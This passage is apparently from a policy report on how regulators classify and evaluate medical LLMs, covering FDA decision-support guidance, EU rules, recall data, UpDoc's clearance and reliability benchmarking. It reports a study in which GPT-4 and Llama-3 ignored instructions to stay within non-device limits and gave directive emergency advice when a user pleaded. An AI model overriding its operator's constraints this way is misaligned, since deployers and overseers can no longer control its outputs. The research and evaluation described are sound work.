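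A regulator's staff would also miss such an error if they only read the output, but they can demand a test on cases where the right diagnosis is already known. A doctor with a new patient has no known diagnosis to check the output against. The test will reveal only the kinds of error that its cases provoke.

### One model at many sites

A faulty program can endanger more patients than a careless doctor can, because many hospitals may install it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a predictive program that more than half of US hospitals had deployed. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

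The sepsis model was not an LLM, and an LLM's answers vary, so a fault might appear in one clinic and not in the next, even though every clinic's copy has the same underlying tendency. If a model tends to understate the seriousness of chest pain, it will do so at every site, and no site's results will stand out from its neighbours'. However, once somebody notices the fault, the company can correct every copy at once.

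### Deciding what to review

A regulator who accepts all four claims still has to decide what the company must prove. Under EU device law, a company should start with the product's intended use, estimate and reduce the risks of that use, and then monitor the product on the market. Onitiu and colleagues call this "forward-walking" and argue that it fails for medical LLMs.

In the lung cancer example, one doctor asks the model to look for cancer and another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The second request takes the product beyond the use that the maker assessed. The maker is also supposed to judge how likely and how severe a harm is, but it cannot estimate how often the model will invent a symptom, so it has to rank the risk by severity alone. Assuming the worst case makes the whole product look unacceptable, while treating invented symptoms as an ordinary quirk of LLMs understates the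 danger.

They suggest that makers work backward, first exploring what the model can do in a task such as answering questions and what uses follow from that. The maker would then specify which questions the product can handle, how users must phrase them, and which risks remain for each, and only then settle the intended use. Freyer and colleagues make the compatible point that tests are easier to design for a product with a narrow purpose, because the maker can more readily tell what to measure.

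*Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, a commentary on the proposal, argues that the problem is not new. Doctors have long used drugs and devices for purposes the maker did not intend, and regulators have come to tolerate this. It questions whether a maker can list every foreseeable use of an LLM, and warns that trying to do so could make regulation unworkable. This is a serious difficulty for premarket review of a general medical chatbot, but it matters much less for a product that answers one type of question and declines the rest.

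### What waiting costs

Review takes time and money. In a 2010 survey, 204 mostly young device companies reported average costs of $24 million for the 510(k) route, with a ten-month delay, and $75 million for full premarket approval. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites these figures, which are the companies' own estimates and predate LLMs. A large technology company can afford such costs more easily than a start-up can.

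Rogers compared types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a less strictly regulated class with similar types that it had not moved. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140% to 315%, and the number of firms entering the device business for the first time rose by 600%. Innovation increased most among smaller and less experienced firms. Serious adverse events did not rise significantly. After a move from Class II to Class I, they fell. Rogers attributes this partly to companies taking more care because they had lost a legal defence against injured patients.

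This is good evidence that the FDA reviews some products too heavily. It is weaker evidence about LLMs, because the agency had eased the rules for established products such as contact lenses and ventilator tubing. LLMs in healthcare are at an earlier stage, when people are still discovering how they fail. Rogers argues that easing the rules for a type of device at that stage can encourage innovation but also raise risk.

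In LSE Business Review, Matthew Grennan and Robert Town describe a study that compared the EU's lighter review of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open blocked heart arteries, with the heavier review in the US. FDA approval required a large randomized trial, while a maker could often enter the EU market with laboratory tests or a small trial without a control group. European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe almost a year earlier. But 20% of the stents sold only in the EU had a published trial, compared with 85% of those with FDA approval.

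Grennan and Town estimated that society would gain most from stent trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old EU rules required, because the extra knowledge would be worth the wait. They advise care in applying this result to other products. One reason for care with LLMs is that a company may replace its model before a trial of that length has finished, whereas a stent stays the same after its trial.

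### How often review misses a bad product

Regulators have cleared AI devices that turned out to be faulty. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA and found that 60 had been recalled. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, 43% of them within a year of clearance, which is about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Most of the recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors.

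Opponents of premarket review can take this as proof that it doesn't work, while supporters can answer that the FDA asked for too little evidence, since the 510(k) route does not require a test on patients. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in the raw figures. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap became smaller and much less certain when they allowed for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one.

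Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a bad device that nobody investigates is never recalled. For more direct evidence, Abulibdeh and colleagues searched public records on the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. They could link 34 to a registered trial, and only three had a trial that tested whether patients did better. A hospital that takes FDA clearance to mean that a device improves health is therefore usually assuming a benefit that nobody has publicly shown. As far as is known, none of these devices was an LLM, so the FDA's success rate with LLMs is unknown.

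### Whether clear rules speed adoption

Some people in the industry want more regulation so that they can move faster. "We all just want to know what our rules are," Leigh Burchell, who chairs a trade group for makers of electronic health records, told a conference in early 2025. Healthcare Dive reported that the group was tracking 150 state bills on health AI at the time. Burchell warned that cautious software companies might avoid AI or certain states if the rules differed too much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which worries about overregulation, told the FDA that participants at its July 2026 meeting on health AI saw a need for clearer regulation.

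There is evidence that they are right about speed. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device of its kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than the devices that followed it. The novelty of the technology explained little of the approval time. Approval became meaningfully faster once the regulator published objective guidelines. Langlotz describes a more everyday version of the problem, in which developers have to repeat experiments because they did not know how much rigor regulators expected.

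Rules can also reassure buyers. Grennan and Town's model predicts that the European stent market would shrink considerably if nobody tested stents before sale, because doctors do not adopt a product whose quality they cannot judge.

US hospitals adopted AI scribes without this reassurance. But a doctor can spot errors in a scribe's draft by reading it, and buyers may want more proof for a product that recommends treatment.

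Rules can also be clear and require very little. Burchell asked for one national standard to replace many state ones, and a national rule exempting most LLMs from review would have met that request. Stern's finding supports telling companies early what a review will involve. Only the stent study suggests that testing itself can help a market grow.

### A worked comparison

Much of this disagreement is about quantities. A simple calculation can show which ones matter most, although the numbers here are invented for illustration.

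Suppose a new product has a 10% chance of being harmful (q = 0.1). Each month, a good product gives patients one unit of benefit (b = 1), and a harmful one does ten units of harm (h = 10). A review takes 12 months (r = 12). If the company releases a harmful product without a review, d months pass before somebody notices the harm and stops it.

Reviewing first costs patients the benefit they would have had in the meantime. Releasing first costs them the harm that a bad product does before anyone notices. If review catches every bad product, releasing first does better when:

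(1 − q) · b · r > q · h · d

The left side is 0.9 × 1 × 12, or 10.8. The right side is the number of months people take to notice the harm, so release is better if they take six months and review is better if they take 24. The two sides are equal at just under 11 months.

| Assumptions | Expected cost of reviewing first | Expected cost of releasing first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm noticed after 6 months | 10.8 | 6 | Release |
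| Harm noticed after 24 months | 10.8 | 24 | Review |
| 24 months, and review misses half of bad products | 22.8 | 24 | Review, narrowly |
| As above, but faults in approved products take 36 months to notice | 28.8 | 24 | Release |
| 24 months, and review keeps a fifth of good products off the market for five years | 19.4 | 24 | Review |
| 6 months, but a bad product also does 60 units of lasting harm at once | 10.8 | 12 | Review |

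If review misses half of the bad products, those products do 12 units of expected harm, on top of the 10.8 lost to waiting. If m is the share that review misses, releasing without review does better when (1 − q) · b · r exceeds (1 − m) · q · h · d. When harm takes 24 months to notice, review can miss up to 55% of bad products and still be worth the delay. This no longer holds if approval makes doctors less watchful, so that they take longer to notice the faults that review missed.

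Review may also deter companies from offering good products at all, and then patients lose the benefit for much longer than 12 months. The loss is smaller if patients have a good alternative. Of the stents on the European market, 81% never reached the United States, but these made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used.

Irreversible harm, by contrast, strengthens the case for review before release. The basic formula assumes that the damage ends when the company withdraws the product. If a bad product kills people in its first weeks or destroys public trust, noticing the problem after six months no longer makes release the better choice. Deaths among patients waiting for a good product are just as permanent, so the calculation has to count them in b.

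The result depends heavily on d, which nobody has measured for LLMs. Ren and colleagues found a median time from approval to recall of 458 days, or about 15 months. That would put the loss from releasing first at 15, which favours review. But their figure leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, which would make the true delay longer. It also comes from devices that had passed a review. Unreviewed products might have more obvious faults, which people would notice sooner.

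The number of sites, however, cancels out of the formula, because a thousand hospitals using the product would have a thousand times the monthly benefit and a thousand times the monthly harm of one. A model's ability to repeat an error everywhere is therefore not enough to justify review. It may be a better argument for starting small, since a company that begins with a few clinics can find the worst faults while few patients are exposed. Such a small start would miss slight harms, as the calculation for the Kenyan trial showed.

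## Which products count as medical devices

Health regulators control medical devices but not the language models inside them. The legal definition of a device therefore determines where companies may learn by trial and error without permission.

### Intended use

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The FDA usually judges this intended use from labels and advertisements, but it may also consider the product's design and how the company sells it.

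A product's status can depend on how its maker describes it. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document on low-risk products, the maker of an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise may claim that these habits help people live well with anxiety. If the maker claims instead that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the wellness policy no longer covers it, even if the code is identical.

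Classifying a product by its stated purpose suits one that does a single thing, because its stated purpose and actual use rarely differ much. But people can easily use an LLM for other purposes. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, describes the result as a gap in regulation. An LLM product can escape device rules if its makers did not design it for medical purposes, even when people use it in medicine.

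### The US test for decision support

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which does not bind companies or the agency. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

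The first criterion is that the software must not process a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern of repeated measurements. It may process a single blood glucose result, but not readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which count as a pattern. An LLM can therefore meet this criterion if it processes a radiologist's report, but not if it processes the scan itself.

Under the second criterion, the software must work with medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. The FDA expects information from these sources to be accurate and independently verified, which is hard to show for a model trained on much of the internet. It is easier to argue that a product meets the criterion if it answers only from a fixed library of guidelines.

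The third criterion requires software to support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment. A ranked list of treatments meets this criterion, but software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers does not, however cautious the recommendations are.

Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how they validated it. In one of the agency's examples, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The tool does not meet this requirement because clinicians cannot see which details from the patient's record it used or which most influenced its advice.

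An LLM can write a reason for any answer, but that reason is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached the answer. A clinician can still check the advice against a guideline the model cites. It is unclear whether this would satisfy the FDA, which mentions AI only in passing in the guidance.

One product can also have some functions that count as medical devices and others that don't. If Penda sold AI Consult in the United States, a yellow note about a routine treatment might meet all four criteria and so not count as a device. A red alert about a child's dangerously low oxygen probably would not meet them, because the FDA treats software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition and raises an alarm.

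### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific answer, instead of a list of options, was a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that this does not exempt the software. It still fails the third criterion, so the FDA could regulate it again by withdrawing the policy.

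The condition is hard to apply to an LLM because whether only one option is appropriate depends on the patient. A product that always names a single diagnosis could fall within the policy for one patient and outside it for another.

The FDA also dropped its earlier position that a risk score for a specific disease makes software a device. It now lists several risk scores among the products it does not intend to regulate, although small changes can bring them back under its control.

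| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| It estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours |
| It summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | It analyses the image to produce the findings |
| It recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | It also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
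| It recommends either conservative care or a surgeon for chronic low back pain | It recommends a course of care for acute back pain after an injury |

The FDA still regulates software for time-critical decisions as a medical device. The agency moved most of its discussion of such decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Gonzalez and Newberger expect the move to have no practical effect, since software for urgent decisions already counted as a device.

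The FDA now appears to expect less detailed disclosure about how software works, which helps companies that want to protect their methods. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute sees two of the guidance's use cases as reversals of the FDA's 2022 position.

The wellness guidance, issued the same day, covers products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and pose little risk. Its biggest change is to let non-invasive products, such as wearable sensors, estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen levels for wellness purposes. The FDA had previously warned the company WHOOP that a wristband estimating blood pressure was a medical device, because blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing disease.

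The FDA still excludes products from the wellness category if they refer to specific diseases, use diagnostic thresholds or guide treatment. A wellness product may suggest that a user see a health professional, but it may not describe a reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse consumers, who would learn that they should seek advice but not why.

Companies can also use the wellness route for LLM features. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no premarket submission, according to MedTech Dive.

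The FDA issued both documents without asking for public comment. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented them as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. The FDA states that a product covered by the wellness policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

### Europe and Britain

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment, whether the user is a doctor or a patient. The EU has no equivalent of the four American criteria. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest class, and in a higher one if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent certifier called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above.

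The difference matters for products like Prof Valmed, the guideline search tool that needed certification in the EU. The FDA lists matching a patient's details to practice guidelines as a function that can avoid device status, so an American company might be able to sell a similar tool without any review.

But the EU also relies on the manufacturer's stated purpose for a product. The regulation's preamble excludes general-purpose software, even when people use it in healthcare, and software for lifestyle and well-being. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose LLMs come with warnings against using them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly uses them for decisions about health.

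A medical LLM that needs a notified body is also subject to the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly. The duties did not yet bind device makers in 2026, so the Medical Device Regulation remained the main control.

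Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. This documentation could help the maker of a medical product assess a model it did not train, but the requirement does not make the model a medical device.

In Great Britain, device rules still follow older EU directives, which place much software in the lowest class and let manufacturers declare its compliance themselves. Northern Ireland applies the EU's newer regulation. The MHRA said in 2023 that an LLM developed or adapted for a medical purpose was likely to be a device, but that a general-purpose LLM was unlikely to be one if its developer made no medical claims.

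### Products near the line

Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker claims it is for. The FDA treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device, but MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots fall outside the agency's purview. These positions are consistent only because the maker of a general chatbot does not offer it for medical use. A company that puts GPT-4 into a health app and names it AI Doctor, as the maker of the blood pressure app did, has a much weaker argument that its product is not a device. Accuracy matters a great deal to users, but it does not affect either product's legal status.

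ChatGPT Health is harder to classify. OpenAI announced it in January 2026 as a separate space in ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and wellness apps, and said it was not for diagnosis or treatment. That statement supports keeping it outside device law, but its design supports treating it as a device, because someone who connects their test results probably wants to know what they mean and what to do next. The wellness policy would be a poor fit for a product that discusses specific diseases. OpenAI's better argument is that ChatGPT Health informs people and leaves medical decisions to them and their doctors.

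An update can turn a note-writing tool into a medical device. In the United States, a tool that only drafts the record of a visit can qualify as administrative software. If the company adds a list of possible diagnoses, that function has to meet the four criteria by itself to avoid device status. A tool that suggests diagnoses from the patient's words might meet them, but one that analyses the sound of the patient's cough to diagnose bronchitis would not. The FDA allows one product to contain both device and non-device functions, and it assesses the device function.

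In Britain, an AI scribe may count as a medical device even if it doesn't suggest diagnoses. In 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told buyers that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation was likely to be a medical device.

The FDA has even less control when a clinician uses a general model to decide on treatment. It regulates the products that companies sell, while states oversee how clinicians practise. ChatGPT does not become a medical device when a doctor asks it about a patient, although the patient may face the same risk as if the hospital had bought a product for that purpose.

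### Weissman's test of general models

*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether two general models, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, would stay within the rules for non-device software if told to. The researchers instructed each model to support a clinician's judgment without giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in urgent cases.

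The researchers wrote scenarios for cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each, they first asked for advice on preventive care, then described an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally pleaded with the model as a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. Because the answers vary, they ran every scenario five times, collecting 25 responses per model to each type of request.

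| Request | GPT-4 responses that were device-like | Llama-3 responses that were device-like |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 36% |

Llama-3's record on preventive care looks slightly better than it was, because in four of its 25 responses it began to give device-like advice and then replaced the text with a refusal.

The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. But they report that Llama-3 suggested aspirin for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and opioid overdose, and aspirin is not a standard treatment for either. Some of the other suggestions, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, were suitable for a bystander, while others, such as inserting an intravenous catheter, required a trained clinician.

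The journal version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), reached the same overall conclusion. Weissman told Penn LDI, his university's health economics institute, that the models gave device-like advice even when the researchers supplied examples of acceptable answers.

The study shows that a company could not rely on written instructions alone to keep those models within non-device limits. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The study does not show that GPT-4 was legally a device, since that depends on its intended use. The emergency answers would still fall outside the non-device limits under the January 2026 guidance, because the FDA still treats urgent decision support as a device function. Weissman questions that rule, noting that the FDA has little evidence for its assumption that clinicians cannot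 adequately review advice in an emergency.

### What the FDA cleared for UpDoc

Accounts differ on whether the FDA has cleared a device that uses an LLM. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc, a California company, announced on 25 June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what UpDoc called the first software device to use patient-facing LLMs. In September, MedTech Dive still found no regulated generative AI device on the market, and a government spokesperson told the outlet that the FDA had not yet authorized one.

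On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281) for sale as a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin (FDA, 2025). The agency classes it as a drug dose calculator in its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms to the "UpDoc Agent" by typing or talking, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. If the patient reports a symptom the treatment plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

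None of these records mentions a language model, nor does the FDA's explanation of its decision, *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. UpDoc submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, but no clinical study. It used the 510(k) route, claiming equivalence to an older insulin calculator that had no voice or chat. The FDA also approved a plan for certain future changes, provided dosing remains deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

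*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, cites a 2024 report that UpDoc's technology used several LLMs, including GPT-4. Innolitics infers that an LLM probably handles the conversation while fixed rules set the dose. It could not tell whether UpDoc's June announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one. The government's September statement makes a newer clearance for an LLM less likely.

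The FDA therefore cleared an insulin calculator with a conversational interface. If an LLM runs that interface, a regulated device containing an LLM is on sale, and MedTech Dive's statement is too broad. But the public record does not show that the FDA evaluated an LLM, nor does it support the idea that the agency has approved one to make treatment decisions.

UpDoc's design also limits what an LLM could get wrong. The LLM could not invent a dose, but it might record a glucose reading of 180 when the patient said 118, and the fixed rules would then use the wrong number. By default, the software limits each dose adjustment to 20%, which would somewhat reduce the harm from such an error. The public documents don't report how often the agent makes errors in recording a conversation.

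### How wide the definition should be

Supporters of a wide definition focus on the risk to patients, since bad advice about chest pain is equally dangerous whether or not the company describes its product as medical. Ostermann and colleagues apply this reasoning to chatbots that behave like therapists. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions even when they aren't marketed for health.

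The current rule also gives companies a reason to be vague about what their products are for. A company that names a medical use for its model and tests it for that use may have to meet device requirements, which it can avoid by offering the same model for general use. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

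Almost any general model will give medical advice if asked. If that advice made the model a device, the FDA would have to review a product with no defined purpose, which the agency has said it would struggle to do. Bystanders might also lose useful help in an emergency. Weissman suggests a new route for authorizing "generalized" decision support, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses.

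Supporters of a narrow definition argue that Congress has settled part of the question. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes complaints that the 2022 guidance held back innovation and added conditions with no clear basis in the law. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy made a similar objection in April 2024. The old rule on single answers could also have odd results, since a maker might avoid device status by adding inferior options to a correct recommendation.

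This argument depends on clinicians noticing bad advice. The health workers in Kano were only slightly better than chance at choosing which of an LLM's recommendations to follow. Most American clinicians have more training and may do better, but the result is a reason to test the assumption. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry that risk scores and suggested diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. The FDA recommends that makers of non-device software describe their validation to clinicians, but it does not check that evidence before sale.

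The case for a narrow definition assumes that a trained person can judge the advice, so it is much weaker for consumer products. Regulators could keep the exemption for software whose advice clinicians have time to check, and look more closely at what companies invite people to do with consumer products. Asking users to connect their medical records, for example, could count as evidence of a medical purpose even if the product carries a disclaimer. A general chatbot without such features would probably remain outside the definition, even though many people ask it about their health.

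## What reliability means when answers vary

Makers of medical devices have to show that their devices are reliable. For a language model, "reliable" can mean that it is right on average, that it gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question, that it avoids disastrous mistakes, or that it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. A model can meet any one of these standards and fail another.

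### Three chatbots and 100 patients

The table compares three invented chatbots. In each case, 100 people describe their symptoms, and the chatbot tells each person either to go to an emergency department or to stay at home. Ten of the 100 need emergency care.

| Chatbot | Right answers out of 100 | Chance of the same answer twice | Emergencies missed out of 10 | Confidence it states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
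| Steady | 95 | 100% | 5 | 95% |
| Cautious | 10 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Variable | 90 on average | 82% | 1 on average | 90% |

The steady chatbot gives the right advice to everyone who can stay at home but in only half of the emergencies. It has the highest average accuracy and its answers never conflict, yet it is the most likely to leave someone at home with a heart attack. The cautious chatbot's advice is always to go to hospital, so it misses no emergencies but sends 90 people there needlessly.

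The variable chatbot has a 10% chance of error on every question. Two of its answers to the same question are both right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree 82% of the time. A developer could run it three times and take the majority answer, which would be right 97% of the time. Repetition would not help the steady chatbot, because it makes the same mistakes every time.

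The steady chatbot's stated confidence of 95% matches its overall accuracy, but it is right in only 50% of emergencies. A company therefore has to check stated confidence separately for the patients at highest risk.

Confidence matters because the right advice often depends on the probability of an unlikely diagnosis. Suppose that missing an emergency is as bad as 50 needless hospital visits. If p is the chance that a patient has an emergency, the expected harm, measured in needless visits, is 50p for staying at home and 1 − p for going. Going is better when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. A chatbot that estimates the chance at 1% when it is really 5% will wrongly advise the patient to stay at home, even if it names the most likely diagnosis correctly.

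The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee has asked for evidence on all four meanings of reliability. It recommended that premarket evaluation cover error rates, error severity, repeatability, uncertainty and stress tests, according to the FDA's summary of its meeting.

### Why a fixed test set does not settle the matter

A program that reads one type of X-ray will keep receiving that type, so a large sample from suitable hospitals can represent the images it will read later. Free text is harder to sample. Just 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient can be combined in more than a million ways, even before counting different wordings and follow-up questions. The FDA acknowledges in its August 2026 discussion paper that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026).

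A sample of questions can still yield a useful error rate if it resembles what users will type. Test writers usually include the facts that matter, but a user with chest pain may not think to mention yesterday's long flight. Ruling out rare errors also requires a very large sample, which Pieces Technologies would have needed to support its advertised hallucination rate. If testers ask each question only once, they record just one of the answers the model might give.

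Public benchmarks also become less useful over time. The questions may appear in a model's training data, or the best models may all score so highly that the test no longer separates them. According to the FDA's record of a committee meeting, agency scientist Dr. Badano said that benchmarking makes large-scale comparison possible but risks overfitting, in which a model does well on the test set and worse elsewhere. Many AI devices on the US market have nevertheless relied mainly on static benchmarks or tests on old data. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA considers such tests a useful baseline but says they are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world settings.

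### The FDA's risk grid

The discussion paper, which sets no policy, suggests how the FDA might judge products that it cannot test exhaustively. It begins with a grid for ranking risk. One axis describes what the software does, in four levels: it gives information without directing anyone to act, directs someone to act, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The other axis describes how much harm a wrong output could do to someone who relied on it, from limited to severe.

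Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces the FDA's examples. A cardiovascular risk score provides information without telling anyone what to do. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, although both products only produce text. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts orders on its own for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke.

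The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. A conversation can begin with general information and drift into instructions, so the agency would consider how conversations are likely to develop. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the same output may rank higher if it goes to a patient, who may be unable to recognise a mistake, or to a generalist instead of a specialist.

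*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, which device makers already use to weigh the probability of harm against its severity. More independent software has less oversight, so its errors are more likely to cause harm. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the grid does not measure how often the software makes errors. The grid can therefore be used for an LLM before anyone knows its error rate, which is left for later tests to measure.

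Covington points out that the grid does not settle whether a product is a device, how much evidence each region requires, or how the regions relate to the FDA's three device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two axes but says makers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product on either. It wants objective criteria with worked examples from different fields of medicine. It also fears sharp boundaries, where a small change in how a maker describes a product could greatly increase the evidence required. Companies might then design their products around the boundaries instead of the risk.

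A hypothetical app asks adults about their symptoms and tells them to call an ambulance, see a doctor soon or look after themselves at home. It belongs near the severe end of the "action-directing" column because it tells people what to do and a wrong answer could kill someone. The Chamber objects to treating every product for patients as riskier, and argues that the FDA should look at how an output leads to a clinical action, including whether a qualified person checks it. By that reasoning, this app would still be high risk, because nobody checks the advice before the patient follows it.

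### Ten elements of benchmarking

The app would then go through device benchmarking, the FDA's term for a large set of tests outside patient care. The FDA proposes ten elements, and a maker would use those that suit the product's purpose and risk. In the table below, the middle column follows Innolitics' summary of the elements, and the last column applies each one to the invented app.

| Element | What the tests would examine | A test for the symptom app |
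|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Time taken to escalate, false reassurance, too little and too much escalation | How many messages pass before it tells a user with a possible lung clot to call an ambulance? |
| Staying within scope | Manipulative prompts, drift in long conversations, needless refusals | Does it give way when a user begs for a dose of blood thinner? |
| Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence where the evidence is disputed or out of date | Does it admit that a set of symptoms fits several conditions? |
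| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | Does it treat a severe headache in pregnancy as urgent? |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, a full list of possible diagnoses, settling on one too soon | Does it ask about recent travel when a user reports chest pain? |
| Working with numbers | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | Does it take a temperature of 104 as Fahrenheit? |
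| Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, automation bias | Can someone who reads poorly tell that they must act now? |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of the facts, long conversations | Does "a tight feeling in my chest" get the same advice as "chest pain"? |
| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | Does the advice change with the user's dialect? |
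| Agentic skills | Safe planning, noticing faults in other software, human approval before irreversible steps | None, unless the app can take actions such as booking an appointment |

The list covers the four meanings of reliability only if the company reports each of the ten elements separately. An average would hide a failure to recognise danger behind good clinical knowledge, as the steady chatbot's 95% did.

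The maker would set its methods and pass marks before testing. Experts independent of both the maker and the foundation model's developer would judge the answers, and any LLM used as a judge would also have to be independent of both. The FDA wants results for the finished product, not for the foundation model by itself. Wilson Sonsini explains that a product's instructions, reference documents, safeguards and interface can all change how it performs.

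The pass mark is still undecided. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) calls the choice of comparison one of the big questions in the FDA's paper. The FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". It also asks whether to compare some products with the care patients would get without them, which might be a delayed appointment or no care at all.

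Suppose the symptom app misses 3% of emergencies, while a panel of specialists would miss 1%, a typical family doctor 4%, and people deciding alone 20%. The app falls short of the panel's standard but meets the other two. The panel's standard seems too strict for people who would otherwise decide alone, but it would be the right one if the app were replacing a specialist service.

Lenz thinks the FDA has skipped an earlier step, because pass marks should come from the maker's specification of what the product must do. The paper does not explain how to write that specification for software whose outputs vary. The app's maker would have to decide, for instance, whether "see a doctor today" and "go to hospital now" both count as correct for the same patient.

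### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a product performs with real users, so the FDA adds a stage called clinical confirmation. The agency lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure, and does not expect every product to need the last one.

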